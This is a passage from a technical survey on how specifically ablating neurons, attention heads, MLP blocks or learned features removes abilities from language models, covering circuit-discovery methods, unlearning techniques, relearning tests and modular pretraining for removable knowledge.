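Comparisons within one study avoid these problems, and the data from Han and colleagues allow one. They selected neurons for individual tasks, not for whole domains. If the goal is to remove only two-number addition, the average drop of 32 points on other formal tasks is spillover. The ablations therefore separate tasks within a domain much less well than they separate domains. By their figures, two tasks in the same domain share roughly a quarter of their selected neurons, while two tasks in different domains share about 6%. However, they didn't test how ablating the neurons selected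 for a task affects that same task, so the specificity for single tasks is unknown.

This result could reflect how similar the categories are rather than how broad they are. Two tasks in one domain are both narrower and more alike than two domains, and most of the studies can't separate these properties. Where they can be separated, similarity seems to matter more. Knowledge of company chief executives is a narrow category, but in OPT-6.7B it separated almost perfectly from knowledge of capitals. Emotion classification and maths are broad categories with different content, but their tests share a format, and Huang and colleagues found no specificity for emotions. Toxic language is broader than any relation, yet removing its neurons from OPT-6.7B badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary text.

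A narrow category may therefore be hard to separate from similar categories even if it is easy to separate from distant ones. The father set in Llama-2-7B would have looked quite specific if Liu and colleagues had tested it only on constellations and company headquarters. To measure the effect of breadth, researchers would need to select neurons for a fact, a relation and a domain using the same rule and number of prompts, then test each set on categories equally similar to its target.

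## How the size of the removed unit changes specificity

Most of the ablations so far removed neurons, but researchers can also remove whole attention heads, whole MLP blocks, or learned features, which are directions that run across many neurons. In models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, each MLP block contains 8,000 to 10,000 neurons. Li and Subramani varied only the size of the removed unit, keeping the tasks, models and selection rules the same. Removing the heads and blocks selected for one task reduced performance on other tasks just as much, while removing neurons had a fairly specific effect.

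### Circuits

The sets that Li and Subramani removed are circuits, small parts of a model that can each perform a task about as well as the whole model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a circuit by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

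Their test uses the same kind of input pairs as counterfactual ablation, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (the clean input) and "The key on the cabinet" (the corrupted input). The researchers run the model on the clean input but replace everything outside the proposed circuit with its values from the corrupted input. If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful. With $b$ and $b'$ as the whole model's scores on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $s$ as the circuit's score,

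$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s - b'}{b - b'}$$

For example, if the whole model scores 0.8 and −0.6 and the circuit scores 0.66, faithfulness is 0.9.

The test for faithfulness disrupts everything outside the circuit, whereas an ablation removes the circuit itself. A faithful circuit can consist largely of components that every other task also needs, because faithfulness doesn't require a circuit to be unique to its task.

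### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

The direct way to find a circuit is activation patching, which applies counterfactual ablation to one component at a time. Patching every neuron on 1,000 examples would take about 350 million runs in the largest model that Li and Subramani studied.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Researchers run the model on the corrupted input $x'$ and the clean input $x$, recording every activation. They then make one backward pass, which gives the slope of the performance measure $L$ with respect to each activation. The estimate for component $c$ is

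$$\text{score}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used such scores to find circuits by ranking all the edges and keeping the top ones.

The estimate fails when the slope happens to be zero at the clean activation. Suppose performance rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. If the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the clean value with the corrupted value lowers performance by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the component's score is zero.

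Hanna and colleagues solve this by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their method is called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the token vectors $z$ and $z'$ of the two inputs in $m$ steps:

$$\text{score}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

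Hanna and colleagues recommend five steps. If the activation in the example moves evenly along the path, the method measures the slope at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they found that circuits chosen this way were at least as faithful as those chosen with a single slope.

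Li and Subramani also used a second method, relevance patching (RelP). It multiplies the same difference in activations by a modified slope, computed with quantities such as attention weights and normalization factors held constant. Like the knowledge-neuron score, both methods deal with only one task at a time.

### The same tasks with large and small units

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect object identification (the sentences about Bilbo and Frodo), multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in a passage, and easy and hard science exam questions. They tested two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B.

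For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of heads and blocks, or the top 10% of neurons. The task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's own selection that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set selected for example $i$ and $S$ is the task's circuit. The study then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. In the table, reuse is a median over models and tasks, and the other figures are means. The specificity gap is in percentage points.

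| Units removed | Selection method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and blocks vary little from one example to the next, but they are barely specific to their task. The neuron circuits are far more specific, although they cover only about 4% of what the method selects for a single example. The contrast holds under both zero and mean ablation. Mean ablation gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

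Circuits for different tasks also overlap less when they are made of neurons than when they are made of heads and blocks. Li and Subramani measure overlap by dividing the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1. With EAP-IG, circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean expressions and indirect object identification were sometimes identical. Neuron circuits for different tasks never scored above 0.19, except those for the two sets of science questions, which scored 0.35 to 0.56.

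The choice of method also had a large effect. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks did. RelP's gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

### How much each ablation removes

The two kinds of circuit contain different fractions of the model, which makes them harder to compare. In Gemma-2-2B, the average EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks includes about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits of that size must share at least 18 blocks, whatever the tasks are. Zeroing 22 blocks probably also leaves the model with little accuracy on any task, so ablating a task's own circuit can't do much more damage than ablating another task's.

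These 22 blocks contain about 200,000 neurons, while the average neuron circuit in the same model has 2,242. Some of the difference in specificity may therefore come from removing about 90 times as many neurons rather than from removing them in blocks.

Results for other circuit sizes support this. When Li and Subramani selected only the top 1% of heads and blocks (three MLP blocks per example in Gemma-2-2B), the circuit for addition was specific in most models. When they selected the top 30% of neurons for each example, the mean gap for neuron circuits fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP. Neurons still seem to have a real advantage, because even these larger circuits remain fairly specific. To measure this advantage, researchers would need to compare the two kinds of circuit at the same number of removed neurons or the same impact.

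### Two exceptions

The neuron circuit for indirect object identification is an exception. Ablating it did not change accuracy on the task, so there was no effect whose specificity could be assessed.

Li and Subramani found the same result with learned features in Gemma-2-2B and investigated why. Zeroing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the top 10% of features selected for each individual sentence greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They conclude that the features shared across sentences represent the template, while those that identify the name differ from sentence to sentence. This is plausible, but the second ablation also removed at least four times as many features, and they don't report a random control for it.

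As described earlier, ablating the heads and blocks that belong to one task's circuit and not another's had a specific effect only for addition. On the other five tasks, the parts that two circuits share mattered most. In the Llama models, EAP-IG selects essentially all 28 MLP blocks for addition and an average of 17 to 22 for each of the other tasks, so the parts exclusive to addition probably include several whole blocks. If so, even a unit as large as a block can be fairly specific.

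### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen of them are MLP blocks, half of the model's 28. Given how many blocks each circuit contains, only three or four would appear in all six by chance, so the tasks tend to use the same blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks perform general operations, such as turning tokens into useful representations, but they haven't analysed the blocks.

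The other three are attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where each directs its attention from the last token of 16 prompts per task:

- The head in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink.
- The head in layer 9 divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it favours the answer labels more than most heads do.
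- The head in layer 15 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It concentrates on digits in addition, on the values "true" and "false" in Boolean expressions, and on names in sentences about people.

The last head seems to find the important tokens whatever the task is, which would explain why several tasks need it. But attention patterns are only indirect evidence, because they show which tokens a head reads from but not how its output affects the answer.

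Other work suggests that some heads are more specialized. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied twelve simple tasks in GPT-2 small. They restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with a chosen set of heads and measured how much this helped the right answer. Nine heads in the first three layers helped on all twelve tasks, while one later head helped on two tasks about countries and had almost no effect on the others.

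Two more late heads helped with comparing numbers. The paper's text describes the other ten tasks as unaffected, but its table shows a significant negative effect on indirect object identification. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure specificity by ablating the heads, so their results don't contradict Li and Subramani's. The results suggest that a circuit of heads alone might be more specific than one made mainly of MLP blocks.

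### Why smaller units are more specific and less consistent

If a model had 26 blocks of 9,216 neurons, and each task depended on 1,000 neurons scattered at random, two tasks would share about four neurons. But each block would contain about 38 of the neurons for each task, so both tasks would need all 26 blocks. Removing individual neurons could therefore disable one task and leave the other almost intact, which removing whole blocks couldn't do.

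Likewise, two examples of one task that depend on different neurons still depend on the same blocks. Removing larger units therefore hides differences between examples, which makes a circuit look consistent, and also hides differences between tasks, which makes the circuit unspecific.

Neuron circuits can have low reuse without being noise. If the method picked 10% of neurons at random for each example, virtually no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. The intact model scored 57% on the hard science questions, so a loss of this size left it doing no better than guessing. The spillover was also considerable, since ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks.

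It is less clear what the other 96% of each example's neurons do. Some probably handle the particular words or numbers in that example, and others may have high scores by chance.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove an ability by deleting one fixed set of neurons, because the set misses neurons that matter for only some examples. Removing the shared neurons was enough to disable addition but had no effect on indirect object identification.

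Changing the threshold for including a neuron doesn't avoid the problem. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons selected for at least 85% of examples, the circuits shrank so much that their necessity fell from about 0.51 to between 0.05 and 0.19. Selecting more neurons for each example makes the circuit larger but shrinks the specificity gap. Researchers could choose a new set of neurons for every input, but this would not permanently remove the ability from the model.

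### Learned features

Researchers hoped that learned features would avoid this trade-off. If neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, removing one feature should disrupt less unrelated behavior than removing a neuron that several features share.

The usual way to find features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It writes an activation vector $h$ as

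$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + e$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant vector and $e$ is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To ablate a feature, researchers set $f_i$ to zero, which subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the vector and leaves the other features unchanged.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments in Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features for each layer's residual stream. The table shows the specificity gap for the three kinds of unit in that model under EAP-IG, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy.

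| Units removed | Reuse | Specificity gap | Average size of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 91–100% | −0.2% | about 23 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Features had about the same effect as neurons with a tenth as many units. Larger SAEs, with about 65,000 features per layer, didn't raise reuse on the three tasks tested.

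Since features and neurons had almost the same specificity gap, much of the spillover in these tasks may come from computations that several tasks need, rather than from superposition. For example, three of the six tasks require the model to choose a lettered answer. Imperfections in the SAEs may also have contributed. On these prompts, the SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this unexplained part fixed during the ablations, so anything the SAEs missed remained in the model.

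### Groups of features that activate together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, removed groups of features instead of ranking features one by one. They ran a prompt through Gemma 2 2B and kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, which left separate groups of linked features. Some groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, or to a relation, such as "capital city".

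They identified groups for facts about countries, word translations and verb transformations, such as forming the past tense. The intact model answered every question correctly. The table shows its accuracy after they ablated each task's groups. When they tested the model on the same task whose groups they had ablated, they left out the questions those groups were meant to affect, so every cell measures the effect on questions that the ablation was not meant to change.

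| Groups removed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verbs | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Removing the country or translation groups caused little spillover. Removing the verb groups hurt all three tasks.

The way Deng and colleagues chose the groups may explain the difference. For countries and translation, they kept only the features that recurred across prompts about the same concept or relation. For verbs, they used the groups found for each individual prompt, which could include features tied to the prompt's general form. The more consistent groups were therefore also more specific. Making the unit larger to gain consistency reduces specificity, but keeping only small units that recur may not.

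Part of the specificity comes from discarding frequently active features. In preliminary tests, ablating those features made the model's output incoherent, so they probably include some that most tasks need. The tasks were also small, with eleven concepts at most, and Deng and colleagues selected many of the groups by hand.

### Features for locating facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared SAE features with knowledge neurons for single facts. In Gemma-2 2B, ablating the features selected for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 85%, compared with 45% for the selected neurons. These figures measure impact, not specificity, and errors in the SAE's reconstruction, which replaced the model's activations, may have added to the damage.

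In another experiment, they also tested spillover by training the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then trying to erase those facts. The neuron method set the whole output vector of each selected neuron to zero. The feature method zeroed only the entries of the weight matrix that contribute most to a feature. The figures below are proportions of questions after erasure.

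| Outcome | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the erased fact | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Fails when the question is reworded | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Features did better than neurons on every measure. The largest advantage was on reworded questions, which suggests that the selected features are less tied to one wording than the neurons. But even with features, the models failed on 35% to 40% of unrelated questions, so the erasure was far from specific.

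Chen and colleagues changed both the unit used for selection and the size of the weight change. Testing a neuron method that also zeroed only the largest entries of each output vector would show how much of the improvement comes from the features. Chen and colleagues' results are hard to compare with those of Li and Subramani, who ablated the features directly and found no gain in specificity over neurons.

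### Shared components as useful reuse

Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour general operations that a model can apply to many tasks, rather than a separate circuit for each task, and that this reuse may help the model generalize. For example, a head that finds the relevant tokens in any prompt would also be useful for a task the model has never seen. If so, a method that finds the same component for six tasks can be correct despite its low specificity. Neurons may also be reused this way, since in the 46-task study, ablating the neurons for one formal reasoning task usually hurt performance on the others.

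Earlier researchers also took shared components as a sign that tasks share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification also served a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that a component can be shared only because the model can't do anything without it. Circuits for addition and science questions overlap too, though the two tasks have little in common. To show reuse, researchers would have to find that a component performs the same operation in each task. Li and Subramani's study of the three attention heads provides a little of this evidence, but they provide none for the MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set.

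Whether the sharing reflects useful reuse or only general dependence, removing a shared block will damage every task that relies on it.

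## Methods that seek a strong effect with little spillover

Ablating neurons had more specific effects than ablating whole blocks, but the spillover was still considerable, and ablating a fixed set of neurons left part of the target ability intact. Researchers have tried to improve on this by scoring neurons differently, by removing something smaller than a neuron, and by training a model so that the target ability sits in parts they can later delete. This training gives the best evidence that an ability is really gone, but it also takes the most compute.

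### Scoring neurons on the data to keep

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which compares a neuron's activity on data the model should forget with its activity on data the model should retain:

$$\text{score}_n = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The importance $I$ is usually the neuron's mean absolute activation on a dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps neurons that barely activate from getting high scores. In the earlier invented example, the selective neuron had mean activations of 2.0 and 0.1, so it would score about 20, while the shared neuron, with 1.5 and 1.2, would score about 1.25. The ratio therefore gives low scores to the shared neurons that a ranking by impact puts first. Like selectivity, though, it doesn't account for the output weight.

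Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because removing neurons can activate backup components. This worked slightly better than removing the neurons all at once.

Their main test was to remove programming ability while keeping performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which they had filtered most of the code. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 5%. When code accuracy had fallen by 80%, accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 20%. At another level of removal, perplexity had risen 64-fold on code and doubled on the Pile, so loss had risen by 4.2 on code and 0.7 on the Pile. The developer can choose where to stop, but a stronger removal always reduces general ability more.

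Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, which fits the earlier pattern that similar categories are hard to separate. Rockets were easier to separate from the other classes in a 100-class image classifier, where pruning cut accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the other classes only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

The results also varied between models. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons in four models and compared the drops in accuracy on code and on the Pile. The largest gap between the two drops was 46 points in Pythia-1.4B and 52 to 60 points in the other three models. Only Pythia was trained without dropout, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized. They had expected the opposite, since dropout encourages redundancy. The models also differ in their training data and design, so the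 explanation is uncertain. In AlexNet, dropout reduced the harm that removing a single unit did to any one class. Both findings could hold if dropout spreads an ability over a group of specialized neurons, so that removing one does little harm unless the others are removed too.

Selective pruning takes little compute because it needs only recorded activations, and all the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. But Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how quickly further training would restore the lost ability, a question that became central in later work.

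### Ablating part of a neuron's range

If a neuron responds to several concepts at different strengths, a researcher could switch it off only at the strength typical of the target. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, call this method NeuronLens. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the network. They found that a coordinate's values on examples of one concept form roughly a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on the target concept, the rule is

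$$h_n \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mu - 2.5\sigma \le h_n \le \mu + 2.5\sigma \\ h_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a normal curve, this band covers almost 99% of the target's values.

Haider and colleagues selected the 50% of coordinates in GPT-2, and the 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, with the largest activations on the target. They compared zeroing these coordinates on every input with zeroing them only inside the band. Each cell shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the target class and then on the other classes.

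| Model and task | Zeroed always | Zeroed only in the band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 / −15.5 | −84.9 / −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 / −15.4 | −78.2 / −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 / −66.0 | −93.5 / −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 / −91.2 | −98.6 / −66.3 |

On average, the band kept nearly all of the impact and reduced the spillover. The remaining spillover was small in GPT-2, but in Llama-3.2-3B it was still so large that the ablation was hardly specific. For one of the four news topics, however, using the band in GPT-2 raised the spillover from 2.4 to 8.0 points. The model's mean confidence in the right answer on the other topics fell by 51 points with the band, compared with 4 without it.

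The method depends on how far apart the concepts' curves are. Suppose that the target and another concept have curves of equal width whose means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The share of the other concept's values that fall in the target's band is

$$\Phi(2.5 - d) - \Phi(-2.5 - d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 93% when the means are one standard deviation apart, 69% at two, 31% at three and under 1% at five. Some coordinates have no separation at all. In GPT-2, the values of coordinate 675 overlapped completely for all four news topics, and for such a coordinate the band gives no protection. A narrower band reduces the spillover but also misses more of the target. At a distance of two, a band of one standard deviation on each side would catch only 16% of the other concept's values, but it would also catch only 68% of the target's.

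Part of the low spillover may come from the rule for when to ablate, because an ablation that switches on mainly when the target is present will have little effect on other inputs, whatever the ablated coordinates do. Applying the same rule to randomly chosen coordinates would show how much the choice of coordinates contributes.

NeuronLens needs no training, only the means and standard deviations from labelled examples, but it has to check every selected coordinate on every input. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who controls the model can remove the check and recover the ability.

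### Removing a low-rank part of the weights

Ablating a learned feature removes one direction from a model's activations. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, do something similar to the weights. They add a small correction to each weight matrix $W$ in the attention and MLP layers:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Fu and colleagues mostly use $r = 2$, so the correction depends on only two directions in the input and changes the output along only two directions. If $W$ is 2,000 by 2,000, it contains 4 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 8,000. Developers use the same technique, called LoRA, to fine-tune models without training all their weights.

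Fu and colleagues train $A$ and $B$ so that the model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. For an answer that is a single token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \log p(\text{right}) - \log p(\text{wrong})$$

The aim is a difference of zero. As printed, though, the loss keeps falling after the wrong answer becomes the more likely one, so something else has to stop the training from overshooting. A second term limits spillover by penalizing any output from the correction on general text:

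$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \text{mean} \left\lVert \frac{\alpha}{r} B A h \right\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the input to the layer and the mean runs over layers and texts. Two more terms keep the entries of $A$ and $B$ small and push many of them towards zero.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the method lowered accuracy on the target task by 20 to 43 points in tests on translation, common sense, moral reasoning, analogies and indirect object identification. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed between 11.1 and 11.2. The average score on 24 tasks was 0.50 before ablation and between 0.47 and 0.50 after it.

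Eight other methods did worse than SCALPEL. Fu and colleagues used each method to identify the ten most important components for a task, then added noise to those components. On indirect object identification, adding noise to the components chosen by attribution patching lowered accuracy by 30 points, but it also raised perplexity to 19.7 and halved the average score. The comparison favours SCALPEL because its training penalizes side effects, while the added noise is not optimized to avoid them.

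The measured effects are also imprecise. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, a tenth of them for testing, so a single answer is worth 2.5 to 5 points. If an edit changes 30% of the answers to 40 questions, the standard error can be as large as 9 points. On the common-sense task, accuracy fell by 21 points with $r = 2$, but by only 3 points with $r = 1$, 4 or 8. A correction with $r = 8$ can do everything that one with $r = 2$ can, so weaker removal at the higher rank must come from the training or from noise. Fu and colleagues instead take the generally weaker removal at higher ranks as evidence that an ability occupies few dimensions.

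The measure of spillover is an average over 24 tasks, so it could hide a large loss on one of them, as overall accuracy did in the image classifiers.

### Suppressed answers and removed knowledge

A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something prevents it from using knowledge it still has. SCALPEL probably causes the second kind of failure, since its loss only trains the model to make two answers equally likely. The original weights are unchanged, so subtracting the correction $BA$ restores the ability completely. If a developer merged $BA$ into the weights, another correction of the same small rank could still reverse it.

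*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) uses the term "robust unlearning" for training a model that lacks the internal mechanisms or knowledge for a task, not just one that performs poorly on it. Researchers usually check for this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the altered model on some target data and measure how quickly the ability returns.

Any capable model can eventually learn a new subject, so the test usually compares the altered model with one whose developers filtered the target data out before training. If the altered model learns the subject much faster than the filtered one, it probably still had some of the knowledge.

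Pruning does badly by this standard. Cloud and colleagues cite Lo and colleagues (2024), who found that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly. They suggest that, after training, it may be too hard to identify exactly which part of a network is responsible for a task. The low reuse in Li and Subramani's neuron circuits is also evidence for this.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method for removing hazardous knowledge, fine-tunes a model's weights to push the hidden states for target text towards a random direction while keeping those for other text largely unchanged. An RMU model can score close to chance on questions about the target subject, but in the tests below, further training quickly restores much of the knowledge.

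### Training a model so that removal is clean

Instead of searching a finished network for an ability, a developer can decide in advance where the network will learn it. In ordinary training, each example changes all the parameters, in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Gradient routing, the method of Cloud and colleagues, multiplies some gradients by a mask that depends on the example. For a layer with activation $h$, the simplest version is

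$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial h} = m(x) \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

where $m(x)$ is 1 for the parts of the layer that should learn from example $x$ and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still takes part in every prediction.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the bottom half. They trained a new decoder to rebuild every digit from the bottom half alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training would have led the new decoder to use any information about 0 to 4 left in the bottom half, so its failure is better evidence of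 removal than the original decoder's failure would have been.

One method removes an ability from a language model by adding extra neurons to certain layers, routing the target text to those neurons during training, and deleting them afterwards. A very short period of fine-tuning on other text then repairs the damage from the deletion. In a test on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the target was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When only part of the target data had labels, the method outperformed all the alternatives tested, including filtering out the labelled stories.

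A model can forget a subject better than one that never saw the labelled data, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to "absorption". Once the extra neurons handle the labelled target text, they also respond to similar unlabelled text and do much of the learning from it. In another experiment, they routed the learning of the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely matched to that coordinate included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed there.

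In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Masking an activation's gradient still lets target data change some weights that should not learn from it, so they mask the parameter updates themselves. They assign a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer to $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and everything else to $\theta_{\text{retain}}$.

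| Training data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Normal | $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ only |
| Labelled as other | $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ set to zero | $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Both |

When training ends, the researchers permanently set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero. The method in the middle row of the table addresses a cause of spillover that selection rules can't change. In an ordinary model, later components may depend on the neurons being removed, but here the rest of the model has already learned to work without them.

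Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on other subjects, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than both filtered models.

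The drawback was a slightly higher loss on general subjects than in an ordinary model, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models had a lower general loss than the ordinary one because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects.

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

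| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out related subjects too | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The masked model took as long to recover as a model trained on almost no biology, and seven times as long as the RMU model. Some of this resistance could come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model that had less training and the same general loss as the masked model. In the later stages, the masked model recovered about as fast as the model trained without biology articles, so its small lead over that model should be given little weight.

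They also measured how much knowledge leaks into the remaining parameters when labels are missing. In a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the number left unlabeled. This leakage shrank as they increased the model from 8 to 64 million parameters.

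These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Shilov and colleagues measured loss, not performance on dangerous tasks. The researchers also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

### Several removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several abilities, so that a developer can give different users different versions of one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP block for each restricted subject. The block's output becomes

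$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the main MLP and the virology module are both on when the model processes virology text. The module always learns from this text, while the shared parameters learn from it only some of the time. Letting the shared parameters learn from it more often improves the model's knowledge of virology when the module is on, but also leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is off. On general text, a random module is sometimes on too, so the main MLP learns to work with or without it.

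Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. They first trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories with four removable topics. The ratio was 0.94 on general stories and averaged 0.95 on the topics they kept, compared with 0.96 on both for models trained separately on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, the ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65 under filtering. The ratio stays far above zero even when a model has never seen the topic, probably because other stories teach it most of the same language.

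In an 800-million-parameter model, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Turning a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering did. The model also resisted relearning from about half a million tokens much better than models altered after training did. That is little data, and Roland and colleagues expect that more would partly restore the abilities even in filtered models.

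The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering had a larger effect on the removed subjects in larger models, and GRAM's effect stayed close to filtering's. GRAM also takes less training compute than filtering if a developer wants several versions of a model, because a single training run covers every combination of modules. In the setting tested, which had five versions, GRAM needed a fifth of the compute.

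### Moving knowledge into removable experts

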